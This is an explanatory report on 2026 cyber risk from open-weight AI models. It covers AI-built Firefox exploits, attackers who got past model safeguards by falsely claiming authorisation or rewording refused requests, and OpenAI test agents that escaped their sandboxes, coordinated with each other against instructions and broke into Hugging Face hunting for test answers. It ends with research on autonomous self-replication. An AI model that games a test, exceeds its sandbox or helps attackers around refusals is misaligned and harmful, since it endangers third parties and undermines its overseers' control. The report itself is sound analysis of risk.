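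The team gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

In each case GLM-5.3 built a web page that took a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox and sent it to the attacker. The visitor didn't have to click or download anything. An attacker with this access could also steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites, and use them to get into some of the victim's online accounts.

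The flaw behind the published fix was not enough by itself, because Firefox has further layers of protection. GLM-5.3 diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. On the most recent versions, every attack also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October Firefox release. They expect this to make similar attacks harder, so the success rate would probably now be lower than six out of six.

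Memorised code can't explain much of this result, because GLM-5.3 came out in August and is very unlikely to have been trained on fixes that Mozilla had not shipped before mid-September.

The $1,000 figure leaves out the cost of getting started. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment. They wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but a hacker like that doesn't usually have a team of researchers to design the set-up. A group that has built such a system can reuse it, though. Firefox ships an update every week, so attacking every version for a year would cost about $52,000 in computing if the attacks got no harder. An organised criminal group could afford that, but most lone amateurs probably couldn't.

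A real attacker would also have to bring people to the page before the next update arrived, keep security companies from noticing and blocking it, and turn the stolen files into money, none of which the experiment tested. The attack gave access to files, which is serious but less than complete control of the machine.

The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a better model might have worked. Early test results from its developer suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model that people can now download, may be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

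The team paid for access to GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.ai. They had described the work as a security exercise, and no provider blocked or refused anything. So the attack did not depend on having the weights. If Z.ai had kept the model closed and run the same permissive service, the experiment would presumably have had the same result. Releasing the weights matters more for what happens later, since Z.ai can't take them back.

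Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can build exploits from Windows updates, whose source code isn't public. Ament and colleagues had not tried that with an open model. From August, attackers no longer needed special access to a closed model or unusual skill.

### How far the lag can be projected

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two closed OpenAI models broke into the simulated network without human help in every run they completed. Zero Energy is much harder than "The Last Ones". AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models did original security research to find one. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

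If open models stay four to seven months behind, one should be able to solve Zero Energy between about April and July 2027. It could happen slightly sooner, because testers measure the lag from a model's release, not from the day AISI reports a result. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones" in April 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model, completed it three months later. But K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten. An open model might therefore solve Zero Energy occasionally in the spring of 2027 but take much longer to do it reliably.

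This projection could easily be wrong. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since repeated a good part of the jump in building exploits. But "The Last Ones" contains a deliberate path for the attacker to find, while Zero Energy does not, and a developer that has learned to train models to follow such a path may not know how to train them to find new ones. The projection also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing the weights of their best models, and they could stop at any time.

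It is less clear what a solved range means for a real company. The OpenAI models ran with their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. An open model that matched them in 2027 would show that it can break into a hardened network that nobody is watching. AISI says it is adding active defences to its tests. Until it has those results, nobody can say with much confidence how either kind of model would do against an active security team.

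## Do open weights help attackers more than defenders?

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that investigators have described in detail used closed models, even though open-weight models can do much of the same work and anyone can strip out their safeguards. Tests of what a model can do therefore don't settle whether released weights add to the harm, because that also depends on which models attackers choose and how much the same models help defenders.

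### Which models attackers have used

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm running defensive tests, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work without their help.

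*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, by the security analyst Uren, describes a much less skilled attacker, a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. Researchers identified him because he had edited his CV on the hacked server he used to launch his attacks. He often gave vague instructions and left Claude to find exposed systems and write the exploits. He told the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one usage policy breach and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and continued.

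The misuse Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 included espionage by a Russian group against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. In another case, criminals with suspected links to the data-theft and extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's API key (the code that lets software use a paid AI service) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

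Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described criminals who had a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's makers. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check on a popular web-based administration tool. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them. Google was confident that they had used AI, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini, but it didn't identify the model, which could have been open-weight or closed.

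Open models appear in a few reported attacks. Google suspects that a China-linked group broke into other organisations' cloud accounts and ran an open-weight model there, where no AI company could monitor it (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). In November, Google described what it believes is the first attack that AI carried out from start to finish (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). The hackers' system compared widely used software before and after each security fix, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. It combined frontier models with models running on the hackers' own machines, which in practice means open-weight ones.

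Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published the same month, describes the closest thing to a confirmed intrusion run on open models. One person in Taiwan used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, and broke into universities and emergency services, stealing medical data. Commercial models helped to build the system but refused to look for flaws or exploit them. Chinese open models also refused, and at least one lectured the operator on cyber law. The operator then turned to open models with their refusals removed, running on local machines, but these worked less well and made frequent mistakes.

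| Attacker | Targets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | about 30 organisations | Claude (closed) |
| Lone hacker in Addis Ababa | at least 14 companies | Claude and GPT-5.2 (closed) |
| Russian espionage group | more than 20 organisations | Claude (closed) |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | software companies, an airline and others | Claude (closed) |
| Criminals with an AI-made zero-day | users of an administration tool | unknown |
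| China-linked group in hijacked cloud accounts | the cloud accounts' owners | open-weight (suspected) |
| Russian-speaking hackers | French websites | frontier and local models together |
| Lone operator in Taiwan | hundreds of organisations | commercial models for the set-up, altered open models for the attacks |

Attackers don't need open weights. Closed models are usually better, and attackers have often got help from them by falsely claiming authorisation. Losing an account may not hinder attackers much, since Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals using automated sign-ups and free trials to get anonymous access to premium models.

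The table does not show that open models are rarely used, because AI companies can see only the misuse of their own models. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may have chosen open models to avoid this kind of monitoring. De Gregorio (2025) adds in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that attacks are hard to trace back to a particular open model.

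The Addis Ababa and Taiwan cases are more informative because investigators could examine the attackers' own systems. The Addis Ababa hacker used closed models and had little trouble with their safeguards. The operator in Taiwan did have trouble, and turned to open models to continue. Several of the commercial models had more or less asked for a letter of authorisation, and Acronis isn't sure whether a forged one would have persuaded them. If they would have kept refusing, the open models made the attacks possible; otherwise, they only saved the operator from having to forge a letter.

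This suggests that open weights contribute more to the harm as closed models get harder to trick into helping attackers. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. An attacker who can't get help from models like these has more reason to download the best open model.

Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some said they only had to claim to be protecting a company from attack. But interest on a forum is weak evidence of harm, and Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many AI-made exploits found in real use weren't very good and that few attackers yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale. Anthropic's cases end in August, when the much stronger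 GLM-5.3 came out, so they can't show whether attackers have moved to it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, although nobody had told them to. Both sides of the debate over open weights now cite the case because Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the break-in.

OpenAI (2026) tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never intended to release. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but could install software through Artifactory, a program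 that fetched it for them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that agents stuck on them rarely gave up. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after the agents' activity crashed it, but did not yet understand what they had been doing, and they regained internet access the same day.

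Some agents began looking for the test answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July one found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the rest. The next day the agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's handling of datasets to run their own commands on its servers. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers and had collected passwords for databases and cloud accounts. Most agents already had the right answers, but they expected the grader to check how they had found them. The grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

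Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the agents from a combination of signals. The security team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first sent the material to frontier models through their developers' commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the material, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

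The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when they would have expected it to take days. Nothing from the log, including the stolen credentials, left the company. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert on its own network, and announced it the next day.

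Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the safeguards on American models had damaged the defence. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a business that depends on open models, argued that attackers ignore safeguards and defenders need the same capabilities, which open models can provide fastest. In its own, more careful disclosure, the company said the incident was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised having a capable model ready to run in-house before an attack.

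That advice seems right, but following it doesn't require open models at the frontier. GLM-5.2 was well behind the models that carried out the attack but could still analyse the log. Analysing a break-in is presumably easier than carrying one out. A rule against publishing anything much stronger than GLM-5.2 would not have affected this investigation.

Defenders could also get approved access to closed models instead of using open weights. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, and the programme had allowed this kind of analysis, a closed model might have worked. Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's files, and the passwords in them, to another company during an emergency. An unvetted small business would not have had this option.

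OpenAI's closed models carried out the attack, so it isn't evidence of harm from open weights, but it suggests what a strong open model could do. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thinks open models will soon be able to hack like this, and OpenAI agrees that they will soon be comparable. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. Someone who downloaded an equally capable model could instruct it to do damage.

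### Access and speed

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a large group of technology companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Hugging Face and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. It adds that many teams can find and repair more flaws than a few can, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see. It concedes that developers can't control released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace.

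Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His only example was the pandemic virus, so he offered little argument about hacking. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, does address hacking. He argues in The Next Web that attackers move faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, which Papadatos calls overstated.

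The letter and Papadatos partly address different questions, so both can be right. The letter is about whether defenders can get good models, and Papadatos is about whether they can act on what those models find. A hospital could have the best available model and still run old software on its scanners because the manufacturer hasn't approved an update.

Developers of closed models can also give defenders access, and can do so before attackers get it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations used the model to secure their software. The letter's argument is stronger for defenders whom no AI company would select, such as a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software.

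### Finding flaws and fixing them

After a defender finds a software flaw, someone has to report it to the software's maintainers, who have to confirm it and write a fix. Users then have to install the fix before they are safer. An attacker needs only one flaw that some users haven't yet patched.

AI has made finding security flaws much faster. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that the 2026 count had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only around 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has barely changed.

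If the total number of flaws has more than doubled and the exploited share has stayed at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. Otto reports that Google's count of exploited zero-days also rose, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. The August figure could be a fluke, and neither count shows whether the attackers used open models, closed models or no AI.

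Recording more flaws helps defenders if someone repairs them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be recent, and maintainers may have repaired flaws that the ledger still lists as open. Even so, difficulty finding flaws is evidently not what limits these defenders.

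The backlog is also a rough guide to what an attacker with an equally good model could find. The best open models trail closed ones at hacking by about six months, so maintainers have about that long to fix the flaws closed models have found before anyone can download a model that can find them too. Open models could also help with the repairs. Google already uses Gemini to write fixes automatically, and a cheap open model could do the same for volunteers who can't afford a closed one. But someone still has to check each fix, and volunteers may be shorter on time than on access to a model.

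Each published fix also opens a patch gap, during which attackers can exploit the flaw on devices that haven't installed the fix. Attackers used to take weeks to do this. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, and the model turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Each exploit cost about $2,000. Microsoft's update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

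In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.8 produced no complete Windows exploits, even with its safeguards off. So there was a capability threshold between the two models, and an open model that crosses it gives attackers an ability they couldn't get from a weaker one. Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox's published fixes suggests that GLM-5.3 may have crossed it for that browser.

How much this helps attackers depends on the target. Mozilla now ships small Firefox updates roughly every week instead of every month, and browsers install them almost automatically. Industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance dates, or run software that only the manufacturer can change. Xiao and colleagues expect these systems to become more exposed as exploits become easier to develop. This is the best evidence for Papadatos's comparison. Over a longer period defenders could do better,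 for example by rewriting important software in programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw, but a hospital can't do that in the months after a new model comes out.

Attackers' skill also matters. In July the security company Sysdig described what it judged to be the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from beginning to end. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) points out that a person was still directing the model. That person had kept no decryption keys and given no Bitcoin address, so the victim could neither pay nor recover the files. After vendors fixed two flaws in the PHP programming language on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most didn't work.

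For now, open models probably help most the attackers who already know what they are doing. Uren makes this point about the models of early 2026, which sped up experts' work but couldn't run a whole campaign for a non-expert. Better models should lower the skill that attackers need, but they do less for a hospital with no security staff, which still needs somebody to run the model, understand its warnings and act on them.

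### Would withholding the weights reduce the harm?

Released weights add to the harm from cyberattacks, though the documented addition is still small. The Taiwan operator's break-ins are the clearest example, and they might have happened without open weights if the operator had told a better lie. The added harm will probably grow, since open models keep improving and the best closed ones are becoming harder to misuse. Attackers probably gain more than defenders when targets patch slowly, but a company like Hugging Face, which has its own engineers and can repair its systems in days, may well gain more than its attackers.

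It is harder to show that withholding weights would help. Withholding another model of GLM-5.2's ability would achieve almost nothing, because anyone can download GLM-5.3, and a hacker who tells a closed model that the work is authorised may get similar help. A ban in the United States also wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing. Uren argues that governments can't win the fight to keep dangerous models from bad actors and should focus on better security instead.

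That goes too far for a model much more capable than any people can already download, such as an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Withholding such a model for six months would deny attackers a real advantage, and defenders could still use the closed models that found the flaws. The benefit would depend on how many flaws maintainers fixed in those six months. At the repair rate in Anthropic's ledger, most would remain when the weights were released.

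## Has a model been held back for cyber reasons alone?

At least three times in 2026, a company or a government held back an AI model mainly because of what it could do in a cyberattack. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two newer models. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Only Z.ai's decision concerned weights, and the company published them eleven days later.

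### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. According to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), the company offered the model for defensive use only, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in September, say the company did this because it expected other developers to build models that were as good at writing exploits, and it wanted defenders to have a head start over attackers.

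The early users included Mozilla, Cisco, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear jump in the ability to build exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Part of the disagreement arose because people compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good, whereas Glasswing participants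 received a much stronger version.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but these organisations were probably also spending much more on looking for flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms than earlier models and better judging which flaws were serious.

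There is still reason for caution. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos found more flaws than earlier models even with vaguer instructions, which would lower the skill an attacker needs. Epoch AI expected that if everyone had such a model, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

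Anthropic gave cyber risk as its reason, and the evidence on exploits supports it. But Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so it could let most people use a model while restricting access to its hacking ability, which developers of open-weight models can't do. By June it was offering Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations.

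### The Commerce Department's order

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) points out that Anthropic couldn't easily separate these users from others, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both models became available again on 1 July. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

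It is less certain that the reason was cyber, because the detailed account comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that officials cited national security and gave no specifics in their letter. The company understood that they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

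If the government had no other evidence, its case was weak. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and officials may have known more than they shared. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually. An official who feared that a narrow bypass might soon become a broad one could reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts checked.

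That would be a reason to take the model away from everybody. The order instead restricted access by nationality, so under its terms an American criminal could keep using Fable 5 while a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders who were using it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and CAISI dates the weights to 16 June, four days after the order. GLM-5.2 was only about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, so it was not a substitute for Mythos 5. But a weaker model than Mythos 5 can find a few minor, known flaws. If Anthropic described the demonstration accurately, the order kept people from an ability they could soon download in a model that rarely refused hacking tasks. If the government feared losing control of Mythos 5's full abilities, GLM-5.2 was no reason to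 worry less.

The order worked because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, the same order would have come three days too late. The order also couldn't have stopped Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing anything. It may have helped Z.ai find customers, because a foreign business that loses its AI model overnight has good reason to prefer one that nobody can switch off.

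### GLM-5.3

Developers that held back weights because of cyber risk are harder to find. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, but mainly because of biological risk. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said early training had raised several risks, "particularly around bio risk", according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* also places the model's chemical and biological abilities in the likely "high risk" category before safeguards. The model completed none of the security company Irregular's simulated attacks.

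Z.ai did hold back weights for cyber reasons. It made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well on a set of tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai added tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model got better at finding them, as intended, but its skill at building exploits grew more than the company wanted. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* puts more weight on the general software training, since a model that learns to understand and repair complicated code also learns much of what it needs to attack it. Exploit skill probably also grew because a model usually proves a flaw is real by triggering it, which is the first step in exploiting it.

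The gains on Z.ai's model card were uneven. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, the score rose from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 to 84.5%. On ExploitGym, the number of flaws the model exploited within a two-hour budget rose from 29 to 105, out of 869. Because CyberGym left less room for improvement, the odds of success are a fairer comparison. They rose about 1.6-fold on CyberGym and fourfold on ExploitGym.

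Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. Selected partners would get the model first, and only verified users would get its most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons before. He compared the plan to Project Glasswing, except that it treated openness as an advantage.

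The similarity ended on 25 August, when Z.ai published the weights three days ahead of its own deadline. Anthropic still decides who may use Mythos, whereas Z.ai's limits on access were temporary, and the company acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model afterwards. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman works for a competitor, and OpenAI's own closed models had broken into Hugging Face a month before his warning.

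By then Z.ai had evidence that its models could find software flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and a laboratory at Tencent. Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, and many of the flaws had gone unnoticed for years.

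The Italian technology company noze checked Z.ai's public ledger of software flaws on 18 August, a week before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. The ledger listed 2,436 flaws, and Z.ai rated 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. Z.ai had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo, which normally gives maintainers time to write a fix before attackers learn the details. Some maintainers may have finished within the week, but probably not most. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could then use it to look for the same flaws.

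A downloader would still have had to check the model's findings. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 crashes, and checking them by hand confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. A model that can build exploits makes this checking easier, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. So the unexpected part of GLM-5.3's training probably made its flaw-finding more useful to both defenders and attackers.

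### The licence

Z.ai also put a security condition in the licence. noze describes the licence as almost identical to the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software freely. The exception is that companies that sell access to the model as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

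Aiming the clause at hosting companies makes some sense, since they can watch what their customers do and cut them off. But the $10 billion threshold exempts every smaller host, and a criminal who runs the model privately faces no review. The clause also doesn't cover companies that build the model into a finished product or only pass requests on to another host. It might protect Z.ai's business as much as anybody's security, because it lets Z.ai decide whether the largest cloud providers may sell its model.

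Z.ai published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence with no such clause. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model. Others had also posted compressed copies of the full model, and one set had about 75,000 downloads. These copies need less memory, so more people can run the 753-billion-parameter model.

### What a short delay can buy

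These decisions show that a model's hacking ability can lead a company to give up sales, or a government to force the model offline, before anyone has used it in a known attack. Whether holding a model back for a few days or weeks does much good is a separate question.

Anthropic's restriction gave defenders more time than Z.ai's delay did. Twenty weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, long enough for the Glasswing participants to search a great deal of code. But the head start lasted only as long as other developers needed to catch up, and Anthropic had no way to extend it.

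Eleven days is enough time for a browser that updates weekly, such as Firefox, to distribute an existing fix, but not for maintainers to write and test fixes for hundreds of serious flaws, let alone for hospitals to install them. Z.ai also used the time to strengthen its safeguards, but Anthropic's testers got past them with simple techniques.

A longer delay would help more, though slow repairs would limit the benefit. A developer could instead wait to release its model until maintainers had fixed the worst flaws the model had found. But a developer that waited alone would risk losing users to a rival, and waiting would achieve little if the rival's model were just as good at hacking.

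Even a short delay can give outsiders time to test a model before its release becomes permanent. The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due out. The main outside assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared after release. CAISI's came 23 days after the weights, Anthropic's 35 days after, and Irregular's and the Japanese AI Safety Institute's in late October. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell. A result like that would have been a strong argument for a longer delay if Z.ai had received it before 25 August.

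## Could a released model copy itself and run beyond anyone's control?

Each downloaded copy of a released model has an owner who can switch it off. In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains computing resources and runs copies of itself without human help, so the copies may have no owner and no single place where they can be shut down. In 2026 researchers showed that open-weight models can do much of this on test networks built to be easy to break into. They did not test whether the copies could survive attempts to remove them.

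### What a copy has to do

The UK AI Security Institute divides self-replication into four parts in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in 2025. A model has to obtain its weights, get access to computing power, install a working copy on the new machine, and keep that copy running.

For a closed model, the hardest part of copying itself is probably obtaining its own weights, because they sit on servers the developer guards. Publishing the weights removes this obstacle, since the model can download them. An agent built on a closed model could still copy the rest of its software to other machines, but every copy would have to send its requests to the developer, who could cut them all off at once.

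Publishing the weights leaves the other three parts. The model has to rent computing power, which means paying and passing a cloud company's checks, or steal it by hacking into someone's machines. It then has to get large, failure-prone software working on unfamiliar hardware and avoid notice.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do by themselves, named this threat "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. The size of the threat depends mostly on how many lasting copies each copy makes before someone removes it. If the average is two, one copy becomes about a thousand in ten generations. If the average is below one, the population eventually dies out, however capable the copies are.

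### Copying without breaking in

The earliest experiments tested whether models could copy themselves on a local machine, without hacking into another one. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had done so. The researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, also described the systems copying themselves to avoid a shutdown and setting up chains of copies. They warned that this could lead to an uncontrolled population of AIs.

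That conclusion went well beyond the experiment. The models already had a suitable computer, so the task was mostly copying files and starting a program, which is ordinary work for a model that can code. Air and colleagues report that in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time, again with direct access to the target machine. The Fudan work did show that open models could carry out the installation step by early 2025.

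RepliBench covers more of the problem but tests each piece separately. Its 20 types of task, all simplified, include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from early 2025, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20. A model can meet that standard while failing about 93% of its attempts. That failure rate may not matter to a program that can retry all day, but failed purchases and logins give people chances to notice it.

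AISI tracked 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves and keeping access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model has to complete the steps in sequence without being detected.

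### Hacking a server and moving in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the hacking and the copying together. They put a model on one machine and gave it a single instruction to break into a second machine and set up a full copy there, including the weights and the software that lets the model act. The model got no further help, and a run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

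| Model | Hardware to run it | Working copies, as a share of runs without a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (open) | one A100 chip | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | one A100 chip | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | one A100 chip | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | two H100 chips | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed, May 2025) | developer's servers | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 (closed, March 2026) | developer's servers | 12 of 36 (33%) |
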